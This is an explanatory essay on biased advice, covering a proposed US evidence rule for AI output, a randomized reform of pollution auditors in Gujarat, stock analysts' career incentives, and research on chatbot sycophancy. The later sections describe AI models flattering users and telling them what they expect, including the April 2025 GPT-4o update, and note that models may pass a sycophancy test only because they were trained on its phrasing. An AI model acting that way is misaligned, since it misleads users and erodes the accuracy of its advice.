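Cross-examination and duties to the court assume that the witness is a person. If an expert relies on an AI system, Rule 702 already applies and the other side can question the expert about the system. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes an expert in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit who used ChatGPT to help write a report and came to regret it. But Rule 702 does not clearly apply when a party submits an AI system's output without an expert, for example through a technician who ran a facial recognition program without knowing how it works.

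The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules proposed Rule 707 in 2025 to close this gap. The first version, quoted in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, would have held "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert to the same standards as a human expert's testimony. Critics worried that this would encourage parties to do without human experts. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, the law professor Andrea Roth replied that the existing rules already let them do so.

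After mixed public comments, the committee rewrote the rule in May 2026 but decided not to put it forward yet. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled an October symposium to ask outside specialists whether it needs a rule at all. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes the courts' AI rulemaking as stuck, with both lawyers and judges objecting.

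The 2026 draft is still a useful list of what a court might demand. The party offering the output would have to show that the output helps the court, rests on sufficient data, and comes from a reliable method that was reliably applied to the case. Normally this would take an expert who can explain how the system produced the output. In exceptional cases, other proof could be enough, such as convincing tests showing a low error rate. The other side would also have to get reasonable notice.

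The draft's explanatory note suggests more specific questions for the judge:

- Do the training data represent the kind of people involved in the case?
- Has anyone tested the system in circumstances similar to those of the case?
- What records does the system keep, and can someone else reproduce the output?
- Have evaluators independent of the developer examined it, and can the opponent get access to it?
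- Has the opponent received as much explanation as a human expert would have had to give?

If nobody can explain how the system reached its answer, the judge should usually exclude the answer. But the note lets an expert overcome this objection by describing how developers trained the system and showing, for example from validation studies, that it rarely makes mistakes. This exception matters a lot for language models because their developers can seldom explain a particular answer.

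A system with a low error rate can still favour one side. If it is wrong in 2% of cases, those errors could all help prosecutors, or all occur in the kind of case before the court. A lawyer can also put the same question to several systems, or reword it 20 times, and submit only the most favourable answer, which is much quicker than interviewing five psychologists. Records and reproducible outputs would help an opponent discover this only if they include the answers the lawyer discarded.

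The committee worries that jurors cannot see an AI system cross-examined, and the note suggests warning them that a machine's output is not reliable merely because a machine produced it. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* also asks whether anyone can properly test such evidence at trial without an expert to question. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor, starts from that problem and proposes treating an AI system's statements as hearsay, in an abstract quoted in Solum's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). A witness generally cannot repeat in court what another person said outside it, so under Bellin's proposal a police officer could not normally report that ChatGPT had identified the culprit. The usual exceptions to the hearsay rule would let some AI statements in. The committee thinks the present hearsay rule probably does not fit, because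 its remedy is to bring in the speaker for cross-examination, which is impossible with an AI system.

### What opposing experts need

Opposing experts help a court most when someone can check their evidence, the two sides are about equally strong, the judge or jury can follow the argument, and experts who lie are penalized. In criminal trials, the two sides are often unequal. In 1985 police in Alabama arrested Anthony Ray Hinton for two murders. The case depended on whether six bullets had been fired from his mother's revolver, and the state's experts said they had. Hinton's lawyer wrongly believed that the court would pay no more than $1,000 for an expert, and the only one he found at that price was one he thought inadequate. This expert said that the barrel was too corroded for anyone to say with certainty whether it had fired a particular bullet, and that the bullets from the different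 shootings did not match one another. This was closer to the truth than the state's testimony, but the prosecutor discredited the expert in cross-examination by showing the jury that he was blind in one eye and had trouble using the microscope. Hinton spent almost 30 years in prison before the state dropped the case because its own new tests could not link the bullets to the gun.

A stronger side can make a large difference to the outcome. Philadelphia used to assign about one murder defendant in five, almost at random, to its public defenders, and the rest to private lawyers paid by the court. James Anderson and Paul Heaton (2012) found that the public defenders' clients were 19% less likely to be convicted of murder and 62% less likely to receive a life sentence. The public defenders worked in teams and had investigators on staff, while the private lawyers earned low flat fees that gave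 them little reason to prepare. An innocent defendant's chance of acquittal probably depended a good deal on which lawyer the court assigned.

Courts can punish an expert for lying only with proof that the expert did not believe the opinion. They seldom get such proof, but an English court did in the case of a doctor, Asef Zafar. Zafar first reported that a man had recovered from a minor car accident within about a week. When the man's solicitor asked for changes, Zafar reported symptoms that would last for months. The first version was included in the trial papers by mistake. Zafar received a suspended prison sentence, which the Court of Appeal called too lenient in 2019. The threat of prison may deter experts tempted to do the same, but it would probably have had little effect on the psychologists in Murrie's experiment, who seem to have believed their own scores.

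## Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Courts mostly let each side choose its own expert. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat similarly chose and paid their own pollution auditors, even though the auditors were advising the state's environmental regulator. In 2009 the regulator agreed to stop some factories from choosing their auditors and to let economists measure the effect. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment.

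The Gujarat High Court set up the audits in 1996 because the regulator's own inspections were not keeping factories within the law. Every year, highly polluting plants had to hire an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the regulator. An auditing firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and it could lose its certificate for a false report.

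Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, though a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless and only skimmed them. Manufacturers then asked the court to abolish the audits because nobody acted on them. According to Harvard Kennedy School (2016), the court refused in 2010 and told the regulator not to let the data "collect dust in the archives of the office".

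### What the reform changed

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regulator's Ahmedabad and Surat regions that needed this kind of audit. About nine in ten were textile plants. The researchers randomly chose 233 for the reform and left the other 240 under the old system for comparison. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
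- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These back-checks were unannounced and covered the same pollutants at the same places in the plant.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

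In the first year, inaccurate auditors faced no stated penalty, though they may have expected the regulator to drop them.

### Fewer false reports and less pollution

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for dust and soot from boiler chimneys, and that 73% were between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The back-checks found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit.

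The back-checks did not bunch just below the limit as the auditors' readings did. They would have if the bunching had an innocent cause, such as plants cleaning up just enough to pass or the regulator setting the limit at a level most plants already met. Auditors also reported fewer very clean plants than the back-checks found, perhaps because inventing a number just under the limit is cheaper than properly measuring a low one.

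The table covers all the pollutants together. Its figures for the reformed system follow from the researchers' estimates of how the two groups differed.

| Share of readings | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Just below the limit, according to auditors | 37% | 18% |
| Just below the limit, according to back-checks | 10% | 9% |

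False reports of compliance fell from about 29% of readings to about 5%. Some of the original gap between audits and back-checks may not have come from lying, because plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, whereas the back-checks were a surprise. But plants in both groups had this warning, so it does not explain why the gap shrank.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reform than in the comparison group. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from a research network to which the economists belong, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison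 group account for part of the difference, which fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings.

Only the dirtiest plants seem to have cleaned up, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit therefore risked little if auditors reported their pollution honestly.

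Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on pollution control, and brought benefits worth $7,300. The cost estimate is probably too low because it includes the price of pollution-control equipment but not the cost of running it. The old system was unusually bad, so the same reform might achieve less where auditors already take their measurements.

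### Why the same auditors became more honest

The reform changed how existing auditors reported rather than finding better ones. Firms with spare capacity could still sell audits to plants under the old system, and nine firms worked in both groups in the first year and 15 in the second. On average, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant in the reform than at one under the old system. The difference across all auditors was 15 points. A more direct test, which compares each firm's readings with the back-checks, found an effect in the same direction but was less conclusive (p = 0.12).

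Nobody had screened the audit firms for honesty, and they presumably wanted to make money under both the old system and the reform. Under the old system, a firm that reported a violation could lose the customer, and a reputation for leniency could attract others. Under the reform, the plant could not dismiss the auditor, and the fee did not depend on whether the plant passed.

In terms of the cheap-talk game, random assignment and central payment reduced the auditor's bias. But they didn't give the auditor a reason to take readings, since inventing a number is easier than measuring one. Separating diagnosis from sale can create the same problem for a doctor who has no stake in the treatment. The back-checks gave auditors a reason to measure, because someone might soon repeat the reading.

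### Which parts mattered

The experiment tested the four parts as a package because there were too few plants to test each one separately. It therefore cannot show how much random assignment would have achieved without central payment, or whether back-checks alone would have been enough.

The evidence on the bonus is weaker. During the first year, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the reform gradually fell, probably because the plants were getting cleaner. Reported pollution then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, but did not jump in the comparison group. Since the bonus began at all these plants at once, the jump could have had another cause, but the timing suggests that the money helped.

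Checking may make auditors more accurate. Under the old system, audit firms that had recently had a surprise back-check became more accurate at other old-system plants, perhaps because they realised that those plants could be checked too. The higher fee is unlikely to have worked on its own, because firms working in both groups had the extra income whichever plant they were visiting, yet they reported more honestly only at plants in the reform.

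Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent readings, or take a bribe from the plant. Plants would still look for lenient auditors if auditors were back-checked but not randomly assigned. Random assignment also fails if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

### How many checks are enough

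A regulator can deter lying without repeating every audit. The researchers estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant, mostly for taking and analysing samples. Suppose that an auditor cares only about money and can save this amount by inventing a report. The regulator repeats a share q of audits, and an auditor who fails a check pays a penalty P. An invented report fails with probability d. An honest one fails with probability f, because pollution varies from day to day. Honesty pays if

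q × (d − f) × P > 26,000.

| Audits repeated | Invented reports that fail | Honest reports that fail | Penalty needed, in rupees | Average penalty per honest audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 26,000 | 0 |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 130,000 | 0 |
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 520,000 | 0 |
| 20% | 60% | 10% | 260,000 | 5,200 |
| 20% | 30% | 20% | 1,300,000 | 52,000 |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | No penalty is enough | – |

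If checks are reliable and the regulator repeats one audit in five, a penalty of just over 130,000 rupees is enough, which is a little less than the fee for three audits. The regulator can check less often if it raises the penalty.

A penalty deters an auditor from inventing reports only if the auditor has enough to lose. The second-year bonus was too small to deter this alone, since an auditor who invented every report would save 26,000 rupees per audit and lose at most 17,500. Taking away an auditor's certificate costs the auditor only the profit on future work. At a textile plant, the 45,000-rupee fee left about 5,000 in profit, and a team could audit at most 15 plants a year. A one-year ban would therefore cost a team up to 75,000 rupees, which is too little to deter even one invented report. A two-year ban would be just enough. But a ban would not deter an auditor who was about to leave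 the business, and neither a fine nor liability after the fact would deter one with no money to pay.

A ban is even less of a deterrent to a team that invents all 15 of its reports, which would save it 390,000 rupees. The regulator has a 96% chance of checking at least one of them, so the penalty would have to be about 404,000 rupees, or more than five years' profit, to deter the team. Making it repay the year's fees, 675,000 rupees, would be enough.

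The last rows of the table cover cases where the truth is hard to measure. If honest reports fail checks almost as often as invented ones, the penalty needed to deter lying is enormous, and honest auditors would do better to quit because they would lose more in undeserved penalties than they earn in fees. If both kinds of report fail equally often, no penalty can deter lying. Pollution is fairly easy to check because a second team can use the same instruments at the same outlet a few days later.

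### Rating agencies, which issuers still pay

*Making environmental audits honest*, by the economists Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, compares Gujarat's old audit system with credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. The companies that issue the debt usually choose and pay the agency, and the agencies' generous ratings helped bring about the 2008 financial crisis.

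The 2013 study cites two papers as evidence that payment affects ratings. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers paid and one that investors paid. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are investments built from bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with new business, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades.

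American reforms still let issuers hire and pay the agencies that rated them. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree that issuers would pay for ratings up front. An issuer could no longer withhold the fee after a bad rating, but it could still go to another agency next time. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 restricted the other services that agencies could sell to the companies they rated. In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

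Assigning credit rating agencies at random would remove their reason to please issuers, but their work would be harder to check than a pollution audit because a rating is a forecast. Financial auditors need time to learn a company's books, so the researchers suggest assigning them for longer than a year.

### Gujarat since the experiment

The regulator's leaders approved the reform for the whole state in 2012 and put it into force in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study. The new rules kept random assignment and a fixed fee, and had academic auditors recheck the work. J-PAL reports that software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor officials can choose who audits which plant. Its account, last updated in 2022, gives no figures on the auditors' accuracy since 2015.

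Gujarat has also begun to rely less on visits. Plants across the state have installed devices that send the regulator live readings of their particle emissions, which leaves less for an auditor to misreport. The regulator still has to make sure nobody tampers with the devices.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that require random assignment of environmental auditors and bar them from having family or financial ties to the companies they audit. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines, and they list among auditors' duties audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company being audited. If that clause lets companies choose their own auditors, it would bring back the conflict that Gujarat removed. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in transparency and in the division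 of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

The national system has been slow to start. According to the National Productivity Council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*, the ministry chose the council, a government body, in March 2026 to run the system. In late May, the council was still telling would-be auditors that application forms would be available soon.

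## Stock analysts and chatbots that say what the listener expects

Gujarat's auditors had a reason to lie because the factories they audited wanted lenient audits and could hire someone else. An advisor with no stake in the client's decision may still mislead the client in order to look competent. Wanting to look competent encourages accuracy if the client can tell afterwards who was right, but otherwise it often encourages the advisor to say what the client already believes.

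### Why experts gain by agreeing

Suppose a client has to choose between two explanations, A and B, and thinks A is 80% likely. An expert studies the evidence and names one of them. Half of all experts are good and always right, and the other half are ordinary and right 60% of the time. Neither the client nor the expert knows which kind this one is. The expert does not care what the client decides and only wants to seem like a good expert.

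Suppose also that the client takes every report as honest. Of 100 good experts, 80 would say A. Of 100 ordinary experts, 56 would say A, 48 of them correctly and 8 by mistake. Saying A therefore raises the expert's reputation from 50% to 59%, because 80 of the 136 experts who say A are good. Saying B lowers it to 31%, because only 20 of the 64 who say B are good.

The client is reasoning correctly, because a surprising answer is more often a mistake than an expected one. But this reasoning gives an expert whose evidence points to B a reason to say A. If every such expert says A, the client learns nothing from the advice. An honest report of B would have lowered the client's confidence in A from 80% to 50%, which might have justified another test before acting.

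The expert has less reason to say A if the client may later learn the truth. A wrong answer then proves that the expert is not good, while a right one raises the expert's reputation to 63%. An expert who has seen evidence for B thinks either answer has an even chance of being right. The table shows the average reputation this expert can expect.

| How often the client learns the truth | After saying A | After saying B | Gain from saying A |
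|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 59% | 31% | 28 points |
| Half the time | 45% | 31% | 14 points |
| Always | 31% | 31% | None |

Even a client who always learns the truth may not get honest advice. If the client starts out 90% sure of A, an expert with evidence for B still thinks A is 69% likely. The expert would earn an average reputation of 43% by saying A and 19% by saying B. The expert therefore says A, and the client never hears about the evidence that should have lowered their confidence to 69%.

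Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) applied this reasoning to newspapers in *Media Bias and Reputation*. Readers judge a newspaper's quality partly by whether its reports fit what they already think, so a newspaper that wants to seem reliable slants its news toward their beliefs. It slants less when readers will find out the truth for themselves, so one would expect less slant in football results than in reports of a distant war.

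### The yes man's contract

An employee can face the same temptation when pay depends on a manager's judgment. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) considers a firm that wants a worker to investigate something but cannot check the worker's report against the truth. The manager also has some information, so the firm pays the worker more when the report is close to the manager's view. This works well if the worker does not know that view, because the best way to match it is then to investigate carefully and report the result.

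Suppose the worker's research suggests that a new product will sell 100,000 units, and the manager's equally reliable estimate is 140,000. If the worker does not know the manager's figure, he reports 100,000, and the firm can plan for the average, 120,000. A worker who knows it reports 140,000, which the manager takes as confirmation, and the firm makes too many units. The worker also has little reason to do research next time.

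Prendergast shows that a firm may do better without incentive pay. A worker on a fixed salary gains nothing by agreeing with the manager, but also nothing by working harder. Prendergast also predicts that managers will make more decisions themselves than they would if their subordinates did not conform.

### Following other experts and avoiding suspicion

Experts may also copy each other, whatever the client believes. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein assume that able managers tend to receive the same information, while less able ones receive noise, so a manager who contradicts an earlier one looks less able. If both make the same choice and it fails, each can point to the other's mistake. The second manager may therefore ignore good evidence and follow the first.

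Some advisers worry more about seeming biased than about seeming incompetent. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, studies an honest adviser whose client suspects a bias. Suppose that a dishonest financial adviser always recommends a certain share, while an honest one reports evidence that is right 80% of the time. If the client thinks the adviser is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, a recommendation raises the client's confidence in the share from 50% to 60%. If the client is 90% sure that the adviser is honest, confidence rises to 75%. An honest adviser may therefore advise against a good share in order to seem honest, so that the client will give more weight to later advice.

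In Morris's model, recommending the share lowers the adviser's reputation even if the share does well, because dishonest advisers recommend it more often. If honest advisers care enough about their reputation, their advice conveys no information. The client's belief about the share plays no part in this, and finding out the truth helps less than it did with explanations A and B.

### What brokerage firms rewarded

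Stock analysts offer a good test of these theories because companies later publish the earnings that analysts tried to forecast. Most work for brokerage firms. Investors use the forecasts, but the firms decide which analysts to hire and promote.

In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) followed about 12,000 analysts at some 600 American brokerage firms between 1983 and 2000. They could not see salaries, so they measured success by moves between firms, because a job at Goldman Sachs or Merrill Lynch usually paid better and carried more prestige than one at a small regional firm.

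Extremely accurate analysts were about 52% more likely than others to move up to a more prestigious firm, and extremely inaccurate ones were about 62% more likely to move down. Optimism also helped analysts' careers. After adjusting for accuracy, Hong and Kubik found that analysts whose forecasts were mostly above their colleagues' average were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down.

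Optimistic forecasts help a firm's bankers win business from the companies concerned and bring in trading commissions from new buyers. Hong and Kubik found that when analysts covered companies whose shares their own firm had helped to sell, accuracy mattered less to their careers and optimism mattered more. Accuracy also mattered less during the internet-share boom of 1996 to 2000 than in the ten years before. Optimism seems to have mattered more during the boom, though the evidence for this is slightly weaker.

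Jonathan Cohen, an analyst at Merrill Lynch, used valuation models and could not accept the figures that technology companies' managers gave out. He left, and the firm hired Henry Blodget, who was happy to follow the managers' projections. After many of Blodget's favourite shares had collapsed, Merrill still assigned him to cover Microsoft, a job that analysts regarded as a prize.

These rewards fit the yes man's contract, since the employer judged the analyst and preferred one kind of answer. They are weaker evidence for the purely reputational theories, because an employer that makes money from optimism has an ordinary conflict of interest and passes it on to its analysts through hiring and promotion.

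Herding is closer to a test of reputation alone. Kubik, Solomon and Hong (1998), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that older analysts departed further from the consensus than younger ones and tended to publish their forecasts earlier. Young analysts were also more likely than older ones to leave the profession after inaccurate or bold forecasts. This gives beginners good reason to stay close to the consensus, as Scharfstein and Stein's theory predicts. But older analysts may also depart from it because they have better information, or because the bold analysts who happened to be right were the ones who kept their jobs.

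An analyst's accuracy can depend on pleasing company managers. Ke and Yu (2006), in *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management*, studied analysts who began with an optimistic forecast and turned pessimistic just before the company announced its earnings. Managers like this pattern because early optimism makes the company look good and late pessimism leaves a target it can beat. These analysts produced more accurate forecasts and were less likely to lose their jobs, which Ke and Yu attribute to better access to managers. The data predate Regulation Fair Disclosure, a 2000 rule that barred American companies from privately giving important information to favoured analysts.

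### After the 2003 settlement

In 2002 New York's attorney general published emails in which Merrill Lynch analysts privately disparaged shares they were recommending. The following year ten large firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle similar charges with regulators. They also had to separate their analysts from their investment bankers, stop basing analysts' pay on banking revenue, and give clients independent research for five years.

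Ohad Kadan and colleagues (2009) compared recommendations before and after the settlement and related rules. Analysts became less likely to recommend buying. Those whose firms had banking ties to a company were no more likely than others to issue a favourable recommendation, but they were still reluctant to issue an unfavourable one. Favourable recommendations became more informative, but the others became less so, and recommendations overall were less informative than before. The settlement may not explain all of these changes, because share prices had fallen sharply just before the rules changed and many firms had switched from five rating grades to three.

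An analyst may also hope to please a future employer. *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts* examines analysts who forecast the earnings of banks, some of which might hire them. Rules on how the current employer sets pay do not remove this incentive.

### Ways to get an honest opinion

The most direct remedy for yes men is to hide the client's view from the advisor. In Prendergast's model, the worker tells the truth when the manager's estimate is secret, and the firm can keep its incentive pay. A manager can ask for a sales estimate before mentioning her own figure of 140,000. Secrecy is harder to keep among people who work together every day, and it doesn't help when everyone in a profession already knows the opinion.

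Anonymous reports remove both the penalty for an unpopular answer and the reward for a good one. Morris identifies two benefits that a client would lose by ignoring what advice reveals about the advisor: biased advisors restrain themselves to protect their reputations, and the client gradually learns whom to trust. These benefits can be larger or smaller than the gain in honesty. Anonymous experts may also make less effort. As a compromise, an intermediary can know the experts' names and withhold them from the client, as journal editors withhold referees' names from authors.

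Scoring advisors against outcomes works well for earnings forecasts, which can be checked within months. It works much less well for a surgeon's advice, because nobody observes what would have happened without the operation. Ke and Yu's study of analysts also shows that a good score may come from the goodwill of the people an advisor is supposed to assess.

A group can also assign someone to argue against the favoured option. This protects the dissenter's reputation, since everybody knows the role required the objection. But it also means that listeners learn nothing about what the dissenter believes, so only the arguments can persuade them. In an experiment that Charlan Nemeth and colleagues published in 2001, people who faced a genuine dissenter came up with better solutions than those who faced someone playing devil's advocate. Assigned dissent is still useful when nobody else dares to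 object.

### How training on approval produces a yes man

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Training on people's scores can produce it, because scorers who can't check an answer reward what sounds right to them. The model is then scored much as a yes man is paid, with a bonus for matching his manager's estimate. Users often state an opinion in their question, which shows the model what answer they expect.

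A model can learn to say what the listener expects without caring about its reputation. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons, and nothing in the question indicates which comparisons those are. The model then scores highest by always agreeing. Developers usually limit how far training can move a model, so the real effect is less extreme, but a slight preference among raters can still produce a strong tendency to agree.

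The preference does seem slight. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to score how agreeable the answers were in three collections of human comparisons. Ties were the most common result in all three.

| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, paid crowdworkers | 35.5% | 24.9% |
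| Chatbot Arena, volunteers using an open website | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment, annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% |

Much of this preference was harmless, because people favoured agreement when the user was right. The collections differed most when the user was wrong. For mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer had a 23-point advantage in Chatbot Arena and a 2-point disadvantage in Community Alignment. The results can therefore depend a good deal on who rates the answers and what the developer asks them to judge. Even the harmless preference could lead a model to agree with mistaken users if it learns to associate agreement in general with high scores.

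Replacing human raters with an AI judge does not necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked out values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge reward agreement. They trained a small model with grading instructions that emphasised or played down each value. Emphasising the values raised inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points.

It is also sometimes sensible for a model to agree with a user, because the user may have information it lacks. A user who says the local bridge is closed may well know. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that when a user's belief conflicts with an apparently reliable source, models more often agree with the source. Training a model to resist its users could therefore also make it worse at using what they tell it.

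### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked useful alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

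Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at the time, and it went with the users' verdict. The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it measured approval, which the new reward had trained the model to get.

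By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the standing instructions given to the model before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when users like the model.

### How sycophantic models are now

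*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models, some released as recently as autumn 2026. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat or which job to take. Both options were always defensible, and Parikh tested each in turn so that a model's own preference could not affect the result.

Many newer models answer yes less often when the user openly seeks agreement ("Luna is the better choice, right?") than when the question is neutral ("Is Luna the better choice?"). The oldest models tended to answer yes slightly more often when the user added "right?". But if the user says "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question, agreement rises by 24 percentage points on average. It rose in 105 of the 106 models, including those in which "right?" reduced agreement the most.

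The user's preference is equally clear in both cases, so the newer models are probably responding to the form of the question. Parikh suggests that developers may have trained them on requests like the first. If so, a test that always uses the word "right?" would make a model look as if it had stopped saying what the user expects when it has not. Hiding the client's view, which works for Prendergast's firm, would also help here. A user can ask a neutral question without saying which option they prefer.

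Parikh examined successive stages of training in four series of openly published models. In all four, later training increased agreement with users who had stated a preference. In one series, the effect of stating a preference rose from 19 to 42 points during the stage that trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Users often cannot hide their views from an assistant that remembers them. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points across 14 models. An earlier conversation that revealed someone's personality also increased such agreement, even when that person was not the current user.

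Models also agree with users more than people do. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models, including GPT-4o, endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases. Most of the human answers came from Reddit, where people like to argue, so the comparison may exaggerate the difference.

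### Do users act on the flattery?

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants each discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with an AI model. Those who got a sycophantic model ended up about 25% more convinced that they had been right, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things, than those who got a model that did not flatter. They also trusted their model more and were more willing to use it again. In another experiment, these judgments did not depend on whether participants thought the reply came from a person or an AI.

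All of these participants received some reply, so the experiments show what flattery adds to advice, but not whether people would have behaved better without the AI. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a group that had no chat. The study's 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to an AI model before deciding.

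The model was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. But it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected the model to push those choices further apart. People who used the model were also slightly more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. A likely reason is that even a flattering answer includes some facts and objections the user had not thought of.

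A version instructed to flatter more lost much of this benefit, though it did not leave people more divided than no advice did. Participants found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version. In Cheng's experiments, people preferred the sycophantic model, but the alternative was a model that did not take their side. Users may want some validation but dislike too much. If so, competition for users would not make models ever more flattering. Conlon and Schwardmann compared their model with 54 others and found no clear trend over time.

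The effect probably depends on what the user needs from the advisor. Someone dividing money between investments benefits from any new fact, while someone who has quarrelled with a friend mostly needs to hear the friend's side. Cheng and colleagues' earlier analysis found that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often. Flattery can also harm people testing an idea. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats a sycophantic model as a biased source of examples. If the model supplies only cases that fit a user's proposed rule, even a user who reasons correctly becomes more certain without getting closer to the truth.

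*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment that compared AI and human advisors in the same situation. Participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

| | AI advisor | Human advisor | No advisor |
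|---|---|---|---|
| Advisors who endorsed the participant's plan | 87% | 47% | – |
| Advisors who openly challenged it | 0% | 3% | – |
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |

Participants rated the AI as much more trustworthy, rational and convincing than the human advisors, and also as more sycophantic. The more an advisor, human or AI, agreed with them, the less manipulative they thought it was. But donations did not differ significantly between the three groups. A difference of a few pounds could have gone undetected, and about a third of those with a human advisor did not believe they were talking to a person.

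The AI's recommendations seem to have changed more than the participants' positions did. When the researchers put the donation question to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. When it named a figure in conversation with participants, it recommended donating about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisors. A developer who had tested the model only on its own would have expected very different advice.

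## Chatbots paid to recommend products

A company that sells advertising in its chatbot deliberately takes on a conflict of interest, because businesses pay it to influence what its users buy. Flattery can be unintended, since training can make a chatbot flatter its users even if nobody wants it to.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, for American adults on its free tier and its low-cost Go tier. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads do not influence the chatbot's answers. By the end of August, ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported in October that more than 100,000 advertisers had used ChatGPT ads, which were available in 89 countries.

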